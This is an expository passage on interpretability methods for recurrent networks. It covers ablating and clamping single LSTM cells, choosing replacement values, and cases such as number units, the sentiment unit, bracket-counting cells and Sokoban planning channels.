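The readout weights show a cell's direct contribution to the output, but not its effect through other cells. To measure its whole effect, one has to change the cell while the network runs and compare the output with the intact network's. One can ablate the cell to remove its influence, or clamp it at a chosen value to see whether the output follows.

The weights stay fixed in both cases. Wu and King, by contrast, trained a new network for each gate they removed, and that network could learn another solution.

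### Ablating, then clamping

It is best to write down the expected result before changing the cell, because almost any change to a recurrent network disturbs its output somewhat, and it is easy to find an explanation afterwards. In the earlier example, a cell supplies 45% of an output's variance, with a readout weight of 1 and a hidden value whose standard deviation is 0.5. If the output's variance is 1 and the cell affects the output only through the readout, holding the hidden value at its average should reduce the output's variance to 1 − 2 × 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.35, and adding 0.2 to the hidden value should raise the output by 0.2. Any difference between these predictions and the observed change comes from the cell's influence on other cells.

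```
choose cell k on SEARCH, then use only CONFIRM
write down the expected change in the target y

for each cell j in (k, 20 random cells, 20 cells that vary as much as k):
    run the network with cell j held at its average at every step
    for each output z:
        damage[j, z] = mean squared change in z / variance of z

compare damage[k, y] with damage[j, y] for the other cells
compare damage[k, y] with damage[k, z] for the other outputs

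for each shift d in (-1, -0.5, 0.5, 1) standard deviations of cell k:
    run the network with cell k set to its recorded value + d
    compare the change in y with the expected change
```

The random cells show how much damage removing an arbitrary cell does. The matched cells are a stricter comparison, because removing a cell whose values vary a lot tends to do more damage, whatever the cell encodes. The cells should be matched on the spread of their hidden values but not on their readout weights, since having a large readout weight is part of being used by the network.

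Comparing the effect with changes in the other outputs shows whether it is specific to the first coefficient. If ablating cell 120 changed the first coefficient by 25% of its variance, but changed most of the other 258 outputs just as much, the cell would be important to the output generally, with no special role in producing the first coefficient.

Ablation shows that the output depends on the cell. Shifting the cell's state also shows whether the output moves in the expected direction and by the expected amount. Because of the squashing function, the expected amount is smaller when the state is already large. The procedure adds each shift to the value recorded from the intact network. If it added them to the running state, they would accumulate to 20 times the intended size with a forget gate of 0.95.

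### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers usually replace an ablated cell's value with zero, with the cell's average, or with its value from another sequence. For a hidden value with average $\bar h$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and readout weight $v$, these choices change the output through the readout by different amounts:

| Replacement | Mean squared change in the output | If $\bar h=0.8$, $\sigma=0.1$, $v=1$ |
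|---|---|---|
| Zero | $v^2(\sigma^2+\bar h^2)$ | 0.65 |
| The cell's average | $v^2\sigma^2$ | 0.01 |
| Value from an unrelated sequence | $2v^2\sigma^2$ | 0.02 |

In this example, setting the cell to zero does 65 times as much damage as setting it to its average, although both remove the same signal. Nearly all the extra damage comes from a constant offset. The average is therefore a better default for LSTM cells, which often stay near a value far from zero.

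Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the opposite in networks that classify small photographs, where setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. Units in those networks output zero whenever their input falls below a threshold, so the rest of the network had probably often received zeros from them during training.

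Replacing the cell's values with its values from another sequence preserves the cell's natural variation. If the network uses the cell for the target, the output should then move towards the other sequence's target. The replacement should be a continuous stretch of the other recording, because picking a random value at each step would make a slowly changing cell jump abruptly.

Morcos and colleagues warn that clamping a unit to a very unlikely value would probably hurt performance drastically. A value can also be ordinary for the cell alone but very unusual given the other cells. Suppose two cells have a correlation of 0.95, and an experimenter shifts the first by two standard deviations without changing the second. Given the second cell's value, the first normally varies by only 0.31 standard deviations, so the shift is more than six times its usual variation. The output may then change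 because the network has never been in such a state, even if it normally makes little use of the cell. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses the problem of interventions that produce unnatural internal states.

Small shifts reduce the risk. It also helps to check whether equally unusual changes to other cells disturb the target as much.

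### One step or every step

Changing only a cell's hidden value at a single step leaves its stored state intact, so the cell's signal can return at the next step. A change to the cell state can carry over to later steps, and it lasts longer the closer the forget gate is to 1.

To test whether cell 120 stores the coefficient's trend or merely follows the inputs, one could shift its state at a single frame and measure how long the shift lasts. If the shift disappears within two or three frames, the inputs are rewriting the cell almost continuously, but if it lasts a tenth of a second or more, the cell is carrying information forward.

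Other cells can complicate this test by restoring a removed signal through the recurrent weights. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started their sentiment networks from random states and gave them no input, the networks settled close to a fixed point within a few steps. In such a network, most of a one-step change to a single cell would fade quickly, and only the part that moved the state along the line attractor would last.

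Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied networks that choose actions in mazes and video games. After the networks adapted to a task, their hidden states followed a repeating loop. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state or the agent's surroundings, the network briefly left the loop and then returned to it.

To measure this, they ran pairs of simulations that started with a tiny difference and averaged the logarithm of its growth at each step over 1,000 steps. The average was negative for trained networks, meaning the differences shrank, and positive for networks with random weights, meaning they grew. The trained networks included simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba (a newer recurrent design), but not LSTMs. The environment may also have helped with the recovery, since it responds to the agent's actions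 and supplies its next inputs.

A temporary effect is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a cell. The result for random weights matters too, because changing any cell will eventually change the output of a network that amplifies every disturbance. Holding the cell at a new value at every step prevents it from recovering, but takes the network further from its usual states. It makes sense to report results for both a single change and a held value.

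### Copies that hide a cell's role

Suppose three cells hold copies of a signal and the readout gives them equal weight. Ablating one removes a third of the signal from a continuous output, which is easy to measure. But if the output is a choice between two words, and the three cells together put the right word ahead by 3 points, ablating one leaves it ahead by 2. The network still chooses correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change.

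The two remedies are to measure the difference between the words' scores and to ablate the copies together. A layer of 256 cells contains 32,640 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so trying every combination is impractical. One can instead start with the top cell, add the cells that correlate most strongly with it, and compare each group with random groups of the same size.

Dropout can encourage such copies, so it affects how large the groups need to be. Morcos and colleagues note that a network needs only enough copies to work without the fraction of units that dropout removes during training. They trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Accuracy on the training data hardly fell until the ablated fraction reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, it fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than in networks trained on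 the true ones.

### Units that carry grammatical number

Lakretz and colleagues found their two number units by ablation. They set each of the language model's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. They used 600 examples of each sentence type and separately varied whether the subject and the intervening noun were singular or plural.

| Subject, then intervening noun | Intact accuracy (%) | Without unit 988 (%) | Without unit 776 (%) |
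|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, plural ("the boy near the cars") | 87.2 | 54.2 | small change |
| Plural, singular ("the boys near the car") | 92.0 | small change | 48.0 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | small change | 78.3 |
| Mixed sentences from a text collection | 93.9 | small change | 75.3 |

A reduction in accuracy of less than 10% counts as a small change. Units 988 and 776 were the only ones whose removal consistently brought accuracy close to chance on the difficult sentences, in which the two nouns differ in number. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their main findings in networks trained from other random starts.

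Zero is a sensible replacement value here. Unit 988 opens its input gate mainly for a singular subject, so a state of zero roughly means that no singular subject has appeared yet.

No single ablation affected easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", because other units also carry number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such units, and removing all ten reduced accuracy on easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten did (1,000 sets were tested). Unlike the two long-range units, these ten switch to the number of the latest noun, so they give the wrong answer after "the boy near the cars". The contribution of the long-range units is therefore visible only in difficult sentences, such as those that begin with this phrase.

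Group ablation also supported the role of units that follow sentence structure, including unit 1150. Removing them together impaired the choice of verb after an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size did, although the difference narrowly missed significance in one of the five tests (p = 0.052).

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, carried out the best-known clamping experiment on a recurrent network. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character), without labels showing which reviews were positive.

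Radford and colleagues then fitted a sentiment classifier to the final cell states and noticed that one unit stood out. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They suggested that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the network had retained.

Radford and colleagues tested the unit's influence by fixing it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. At +1, the network produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. The negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. The researchers thought this might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one.

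Clamping the unit changed the sentiment of the generated text in the predicted direction, which is strong evidence that the unit can influence the text. The size of the effect is less clear. Radford and colleagues print a handful of random samples, but don't report how many reviews changed sentiment or what happens when other units are clamped to the same values. Clamping the unit at 1 or −1 also held it at the edge of its range, since the squashed value of an LSTM cell approaches these limits without reaching them. And because the network takes its own output as input, one negative word makes further negative words more likely. Feeding the network a fixed text and measuring the probabilities of the next words would separate the unit's influence from this feedback.

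Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that one unit holds nearly all the information about sentiment. They trained new classifiers on the network's final states using all the units, only the sentiment unit, or every unit except that one. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford film sentences (%) | Rotten Tomatoes (%) | Amazon (%) | IMDB (%) |
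|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Deleting the sentiment unit hardly mattered. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. The other units therefore held plenty of information about sentiment, contrary to what Radford and colleagues had suggested.

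However, the sentiment unit may still have mattered to the network. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it only from the features they gave a new classifier, which could learn to rely on other units instead, and the language model itself ran with the unit in place. Their experiment tests whether other units also carry the information. Ablating the unit during prediction, without retraining, would measure how much the language model relies on it. The two results are compatible if many units carry sentiment information and one of them still strongly influences the next character.

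They also found that the final states depend heavily on the last words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford test sentence reduced the all-unit classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. A unit whose final state predicts a review's sentiment may partly reflect the last few words, which fits Radford and colleagues' description of their unit as an estimate of local sentiment.

More recent work on sentiment looks for directions instead of single units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the sentiment in a range of large language models, and that interventions along this direction show that it is causally relevant.

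### Ranking units before ablating them

Researchers have also used ablation to check rankings that involve no target signal. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, reasoned that if separately trained networks develop similar units, those units are probably important. They trained 18 LSTM models, each on 500,000 sentences. Fifteen translated English into one of five languages and three reproduced the English sentence. One of their methods scored each unit by its best match in any other model:

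$$ \text{score}(i) = \max_{m',\,j} \big|\rho(x_i,\,x_j^{m'})\big| . $$

Here $x_i$ is the series of values that unit $i$ takes as its model reads the test sentences, $x_j^{m'}$ is the corresponding series for unit $j$ of another model $m'$, and $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation. The arbitrary numbering of units doesn't matter, because the search covers every unit of the other models.

To test the ranking, they ran the encoder (the part that reads the English sentence) to the end, set chosen units to zero in all its hidden states, and then generated the translation with the rest of the network. Because the encoder had already finished, its recurrence could not restore the missing values. In an English-to-Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 of 500 units lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations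 on a scale of 0 to 100.

This shows that correlation between networks can help find important units, but it doesn't identify what those units encode. Position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance in one top unit and 88% in another. Bau and colleagues don't describe matching the two groups for variance, so some of the difference may come from how active the units are.

They then tried to control the translation by clamping. To change a verb's tense, for example, they set a tense unit at that verb to

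$$ \alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1-\mu_2) , $$

where $\mu_1$ is the unit's average for the original tense, $\mu_2$ its average for the desired tense, and $\beta$ sets the size of the change. With these definitions, a $\beta$ of −1 puts the unit at its average for the desired tense, and more negative values push it further.

Changing a single unit turned the past tense into the present in 67% of cases and the present into the past in 49%. Clamping the five best units for number succeeded in 37% of cases, and clamping the five best for gender succeeded in 21%. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network spreads number and gender over more units than it does tense.

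Some of the clamped values were far outside the range of −1 to 1 where an LSTM's hidden values normally stay. In the paper's examples, the French translation changed tense at −20 and the Chinese one at −50. Increasing the change to a number unit eventually turned "the interested parties" into a Spanish phrase meaning roughly "great useful", which was singular but otherwise nonsense. Success at such values shows that a unit can force a change, but it is little evidence of how much the unit influences ordinary translations.

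Hasani and colleagues ranked LSTM cells by how strongly each one responded to a step and a sine wave when isolated with its own input and recurrent weights. They checked the ranking by ablation, removing the cells one at a time from trained networks of 128 cells. In the networks that forecast carbon dioxide levels and classified handwritten digits, removing the cells with the strongest responses tended to harm performance most. The pattern was weaker for share prices, where it depended mostly on cells at the extremes of the ranking.

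Hasani and colleagues found that the error of a network that predicted protein structure stayed about the same whichever cell they removed. They say this agrees with their method, which they report predicted roughly equal contributions from the cells. But their table shows that the cells' responses to the sine wave varied much more in the protein network (0.68 ± 0.22) than in the carbon dioxide network (0.27 ± 0.04). If response strength predicted importance in general, removing cells from the protein network should have produced a clearer pattern in the error. An isolated cell also lacks the signals it normally receives from other cells, so its response can't reveal a role that depends on them.

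### Do easily interpreted units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested directly whether units with a clear meaning are more important. They measured each unit's class selectivity,

$$ \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}} , $$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all other classes. The result is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. They then ablated the units and measured how much the network's error increased.

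In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. Selective units showed no sign of mattering more in a larger photograph classifier either. Morcos and colleagues conclude that methods that explain a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

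Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one formula. But all three networks were feed-forward, and Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity only for classes. A memory cell that feeds directly into a weighted-sum readout is different, because its share of the output's variance depends directly on its correlation with the output. Correlation should therefore predict the cell's direct importance to some extent, unless differences in weight and spread between cells outweigh it.

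The main reply is that overall performance is the wrong measure for a specialised unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit from an image classifier hardly changed overall accuracy but could sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes. In one layer, the largest drop for a single class was 50%, and more than half of the units caused a drop above 10% for some class. Removing the five units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28%.

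Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, because each is the drop for the worst-affected class, and one of the datasets, ImageNet, had only 50 test images per class. Suppose removing a unit made 2% of the answers wrong at random. The average class would lose one correct answer, but the worst-affected of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would typically lose five or six. That is a drop of 10% to 12%, so chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 50%.

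Gains can also offset losses in an overall average. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the filters in single layers of an image classifier and found that accuracy improved for some classes.

Lakretz and colleagues found the same problem in an LSTM. Removing unit 988 had no large effect on the mixed collection of sentences, but it reduced accuracy to near chance on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. Averaging the error over all 259 outputs of the speech network could likewise hide the effect of removing a cell that mattered only for the first coefficient. An interpretable unit may therefore be essential for one output or one kind of input and nearly irrelevant to average performance.

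### Swapping a signal that no single cell holds

Recent interventions on recurrent networks often change a combination of units. Grant and colleagues did this with their counting networks, using a method called distributed alignment search. They multiply the hidden state by a rotation matrix $Q$, which re-expresses it in new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the original units. They then replace a few of these coordinates with values from another sequence and rotate the result back:

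$$ h^{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((1-D)\,Q\,h^{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{source}}\big) . $$

The matrix $D$ selects the coordinates to replace. Swapping a single cell is the special case in which $Q$ changes nothing and $D$ selects one coordinate.

Suppose the network has seen three symbols in one sequence and eight in another. If the chosen coordinates hold the count, copying their values from the second sequence into the first should make the network produce eight responses instead of three. Training adjusts $Q$ until such swaps have the expected effect, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The standard score, described in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, is the network's accuracy after swaps on new data.

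Grant and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, and all but a few transformers exceeded 99% accuracy on the task. They found that the recurrent networks keep a single count that rises during the demonstration and falls during the response. They found the count in combinations of units, not in individual ones. The networks matched this account very well in some cases, approximately in others, and sometimes not at all, depending on the design and size of the network and the details of the task.

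Ablating a single cell may have little effect even when the network depends entirely on the signal, because the signal is a weighted sum of many cells. The method chooses $Q$ for its effect on the output, so a good score may partly reflect the flexibility of the search. Testing on new sequences guards against overfitting, and repeating the search on a network with random weights would show how much control the method can achieve without a learned count.

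### Combining correlation and ablation

In the earlier three-cell example, one cell matched the output perfectly but had no effect on it, while another had a large effect but no correlation. The table gives an interpretation of each possible combination of correlation and effect. "High" and "large" mean clearly above the results for control cells.

| Correlation with the target | Effect of ablation | What the combination supports |
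|---|---|---|
| High | Large, mainly on the target | The network uses the cell for the target. The case is stronger if small shifts move the output by the expected amount. |
| High | Large on most outputs | The cell matters, but perhaps for a broader signal such as loudness or position. Other inputs or targets are needed to separate these. |
| High | Small | The cell follows the target but adds little that other cells don't supply. Ablating it together with its copies can show whether the group matters. |
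| Low | Large | The cell may cancel an unwanted signal, control other cells' gates or hold part of a combination. Unnatural values could also explain the effect. |
| Low | Small | There is no evidence that the cell matters for this target on the inputs tested. It may still matter on rarer inputs or as part of a group. |

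## On which tasks and architectures single cells can be read

Nobody knows in advance which quantities a network trained on speech or river data has to store, so when no cell matches a signal, the method may have failed or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong signal. Some artificial tasks avoid this problem. For example, a network that checks whether brackets balance must track how many are open, and the experimenter can calculate that number exactly at every step.

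### Counting brackets

Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained small networks to read a string of brackets and predict, after each one, which brackets could come next. An opening bracket can always come next, but a closing bracket can do so only if a matching one is open. The correct output therefore depends only on whether the number of open brackets, or depth, is above zero. Since neither this output nor the single bracket read at each step gives the depth itself, a cell that matches the depth can't simply be copying either one.

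A one-cell counter is easy to build by hand. Large positive biases keep all three gates close to 1, and the weights make the proposed contribution 0.5 for an opening bracket and −0.5 for a closing one. With a bias of 10, the forget gate is 0.99995, so the cell loses only about 0.5% of a stored value in 100 steps. The readout allows a closing bracket whenever the squashed cell value is above 0.23, halfway between its values at depths 0 and 1. The table compares this counter with one whose forget gate is 0.98.

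| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell, forget gate near 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Cell, forget gate 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.47 | −0.04 | 0.46 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.06 |

The correlation with depth is 1 for the good counter and 0.999 for the leaky one. On a string of ten opening brackets followed by ten closing ones, the leaky counter still has a correlation of 0.98, but no threshold on the cell can separate one open bracket from none. After nine closing brackets, one bracket is still open and the cell is at −0.34, which is lower than the −0.04 it reaches in the table when no bracket is open.

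A cell that counts bracket depth perfectly can still correlate weakly with the output. In the same 20-step string, a closing bracket can come next at every step but the last, so the output hardly varies and its correlation with the depth is only 0.39. A researcher who ranked cells by their correlation with this output could easily overlook the cell that determines it.

Suzgun and colleagues also used strings with several types of bracket. In the interleaved version, each type only has to balance separately, so "([)]" is valid and the network needs one count per type. In the nested version, a closing bracket must match the most recent open one. The networks were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 52 to 100. The table shows the percentage of test strings on which they made every prediction correctly, as a median over ten runs.

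| Task | Hidden units | Simple recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 3 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Two types, interleaved | 4 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Six types, interleaved | 8 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Two types, nested | 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In an LSTM trained on six interleaved bracket types, six of the eight units behaved like separate counters, each following the depth of one type. Some units in these networks counted the length of the string instead. Suzgun and colleagues show the matches in plots and report no correlations. They generated the interleaved strings with a grammar that always nests brackets, so strings like "([)]" never occurred. Adding such strings would let the six depths vary more freely and make it easier to tell which one a cell follows.

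An LSTM with a single hidden unit also learned the task with one type of bracket, but that unit had to hold the count because there was no other. The result for six types is more informative because a network with eight units could have stored sums and differences of the counts.

The nested task requires a network to remember the order of the open brackets, not just how many there are of each type. After "([" only a square bracket can close, and after "[(" only a round one can, although the counts are the same. Ten open brackets of two types have 1,024 possible orders. Suzgun and colleagues plotted the states of a four-unit LSTM on this task and saw repeating patterns that suggested a complicated form of counting. But the network failed the task, so we can't learn from its cells how a successful network would store the order.

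Another four-unit LSTM, which only had to predict the last closing bracket of a nested string, did so perfectly. But its cells also seemed to be counting in some complicated way, so good performance doesn't guarantee that the cells are easy to read.

Grant and colleagues, by contrast, found that combinations of units represented the counts in their recurrent networks. The number of spare units may explain the difference, though the tasks and methods of analysis also differed. One could test this by training LSTMs with 8, 64 and 256 units on the same bracket sequences and comparing how strongly the best single cell in each correlates with nesting depth.

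### Cells in text, handwriting and a game

Ordinary text also contains variables that one can calculate exactly. For *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, researchers coloured each character of *War and Peace* or the Linux source code according to a cell's squashed value. One cell they found started high at the beginning of each line and declined with every character until the next line. Others switched on inside the brackets after an "if", or grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. One of the quotation cells described earlier stayed on for about 230 characters. The researchers suggest that such cells first learn shorter patterns and then generalise.

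"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" presents cells chosen because they were interpretable, so its examples don't show how common such cells are. Its LSTM predicted special characters that require a long memory better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters did. The LSTM must therefore retain some information from further back, but the comparison doesn't show which cells hold it. A researcher could check the cell that appears to track line length by correlating its state with the number of characters since the last line break, then ablating it and measuring the change in the predicted probability of a new line.

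A handwriting network is closer to the speech case because its outputs are continuous curves. Fabi, Otte and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Efficient Learning and Compositionality in Generative LSTM Networks*, trained an LSTM with 100 units to draw the letters a to m. Its outputs were the pen's horizontal and vertical movement, its pressure, and the start of each stroke. The only input was the letter's identity, which stayed the same at every step, so any variation in the cells while the network drew a letter came from the network's own dynamics rather than from a changing input.

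The researchers then gave the network one example of each letter from n to z and adjusted only the weights leading into the layer before the LSTM. The network learned to draw the new letters. The cell states formed similar patterns across many units when the network drew a "v" and the v-shaped part of a "y". Fabi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the LSTM recombines parts of letters it has already learned.

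The same procedure failed on an untrained network for every letter except "v", which supports their interpretation. But "v" is also the letter in their clearest comparison of cell states, so a similar pattern for "v" and "y" might appear even in a network that has not learned letter parts. They also show only a few examples and do not single out any cell. Ranking the 100 cells for each letter by their correlation with the pen's vertical movement would show whether one cell tracks that movement in every letter.

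*LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* (Stepanik, 2023) reports a case where single units seemed unreadable. People played a version of rock-paper-scissors against a computer opponent that reasoned at one of three levels. At level 0 it chose each move with a fixed probability, at level 1 it played the best response to a level-0 player, and at level 2 it played the best response to a level-1 player. An LSTM with 50 hidden units learned to predict the opponent's next move with 92% accuracy, excluding rounds in which the opponent deliberately moved at random.

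Stepanik plotted the individual hidden values and saw no obvious relation to the opponent's level. But classifiers that used all 50 values identified the level in over 99% of test cases after a few rounds. He concludes that the network encodes the level in combinations of units.

This conclusion needs a stronger test, because Stepanik examined the units only by eye and did not rank them. A correlation within one block of rounds would be undefined, since the opponent's level stayed constant. One could instead pool the blocks and measure how well each unit separates one level from the others. Stepanik also joined pairs of blocks so that the level changed halfway through, and any unit that switches with the level would show up in these sequences.

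Stepanik trained a separate classifier for each round, so a unit could encode different things in rounds 5 and 30 without reducing the classifiers' accuracy. He also doesn't report a comparison with an untrained LSTM.

Patterns in individual cells can also be harder to identify in larger LSTMs, even when the task stays the same. Smith, Smith and colleagues argue this using a simple square wave in *Visualising State Space Representations of LSTM Networks*. They plot the two main directions of variation in the state instead of individual cells.

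### Why a single cell is a meaningful unit

Sometimes a network's units are an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This is true of a linear recurrent network, which multiplies its state by a fixed matrix, adds the weighted input, and outputs a weighted sum of the state. If we rotate the state and adjust the weights to match, each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, but the outputs are exactly the same. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of units over the other.

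An LSTM does not allow this because its gates act on each entry separately. Suppose two cells hold 3 and 1, the first has a forget gate of 1, the second has a forget gate of 0, and neither receives anything new. The state changes from (3, 1) to (3, 0). After rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees, one can describe the same state by the sum and the difference of the two cells, each divided by $\sqrt2$:

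| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original cells | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Rotated coordinates | 2.83, 1.41 | 2.12, 2.12 |

The second rotated coordinate grows from 1.41 to 2.12. A forget gate can't produce this growth because it never exceeds 1. In general, if $Q$ is the rotation, the rotated state would need the update

$$ Q\,\mathrm{diag}(f_t)\,Q^{\top} $$

in place of the forget gates, and this matrix usually mixes the coordinates. The original cells are therefore special to the LSTM's computation.

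The squashing function has a similar effect. Suppose a network stores two bracket counts, with a step of 0.5 per bracket, as their sum and difference. The readout can add the two squashed values to estimate the first count. If five brackets of the second type and none of the first are open, opening one of the first type raises this total from 0 to only 0.03. With a separate cell for each count, the squashed value would rise from 0 to 0.46. This may help explain why Suzgun and colleagues found separate counters.

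The argument is weaker for cells whose gates always have the same values, because the gates then act on any mixture of those cells in the same way. The squashing function also does little to distinguish the cells if their values stay near zero, where it is nearly linear. In the text networks, for example, some forget gates were almost always close to 1, so they hardly distinguish their cells from one another, though the input and output gates still may.

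A cell can be a distinct part of the computation without having a simple meaning, because the network can spread a signal over many cells, as some of the river models appear to do.

### Comparing retrained networks

Although an LSTM's state can't be rotated freely, one can still renumber its cells or reverse their signs without changing the outputs. Reversing a cell's sign takes three steps:

1. Negate the weights and bias that produce the cell's proposed contribution. Its state then changes sign at every step.
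2. Since $\tanh(-c)=-\tanh(c)$, its hidden value changes sign too. Negate every weight that reads this hidden value, including those in the readout.
3. Negate the cell's peephole weights, if it has any, so that its gates keep the same values.

Training from random weights does not favour any particular cell number or sign. If a retrained speech network had one cell that tracked the first mel-cepstral coefficient, it would be cell 120 in only one of every 256 runs on average, and its correlation would be negative in about half of all runs.

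Averaging the signed correlations over several runs would therefore be misleading. If the best cells of five networks had correlations of 0.90, −0.88, 0.91, −0.90 and 0.87, the average would be 0.18, although every network had a cell that followed the signal closely. The average of the absolute values would be 0.89.

Comparisons between networks work better with quantities that don't depend on the order or sign of the cells. One is the best absolute correlation in each network, alongside that network's own mismatched scores. Another is the number of cells a probe needs to score nearly as well as it does with all of them. A third is how much ablating the best cell changes the target.

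The matching method that Bau and colleagues applied to their translation models can find a cell's counterpart in another network. For two networks of 256 cells each, the method produces 65,536 correlations, so the best match again needs to be compared with results from mismatched sequences.

A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often training produces a readable cell. Even if five out of five networks have one, the true share could be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%.

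### Recurrent networks that plan in Sokoban

Recent work on the puzzle game Sokoban shows that probing and searching for single units can give quite different results on the same kind of network. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move would do.

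Their design, called DRC, has three layers of convolutional LSTM. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one cell for each square of the board. The weights are the same for every square, which makes a channel more likely to have the same meaning across the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, fitted linear probes to the cell states. One probe used the 32 values at a square's position to predict which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

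Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They built puzzles with a short route and a long route, and added the probes' weight vectors to the cell states to make the agent choose the long one. Depending on the layer, this succeeded in 90% to 99% of puzzles about the agent's own route and 56% to 81% of those about a box's route. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of the agent puzzles and 4% to 32% of the box puzzles. The cell states therefore contain a plan that influences the agent's moves, but they read the plan from all 32 channels together.

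Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected the hidden state of another DRC network one channel at a time. They found that many channels each represent moves in one direction. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong value at a square means that a box there will later move right. Of the 96 channels, 20 represented box movements, 10 represented the agent's movements, 29 combined several directions, and 21 could not be labeled.

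Some channels use negative values for a planned move, and the maps are offset from the board by a square or two. The researchers tried 25 shifts for each channel, much as one tries different lags between a memory cell and a signal.

To test whether these channels carry the plan, they set each chosen channel's previous value to zero at every step and let the network recompute the channel from the current board and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 channels that represented paths reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

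Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with interventions based on probes:

| What they changed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3 |
| Probe for box movements | 82.5 |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2 |
| Probe for agent movements | 20.7 |

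They suggest that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The difference is clear for agent movements but small for box movements, where the margins of error overlap. The scores are for groups of channels, so they don't measure the effect of one channel alone.

Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's values from what was on the board and where the agent and boxes would later move. The correlations between predicted and actual values were fairly modest. For the box channels, they averaged 0.66, compared with 0.21 using the board alone. A strict threshold such as 0.9 would have excluded channels that clearly affect what the agent does. The researchers note that their simple on/off features can't capture gradual changes in a plan or alternatives that the network later drops, so the true match may be closer.

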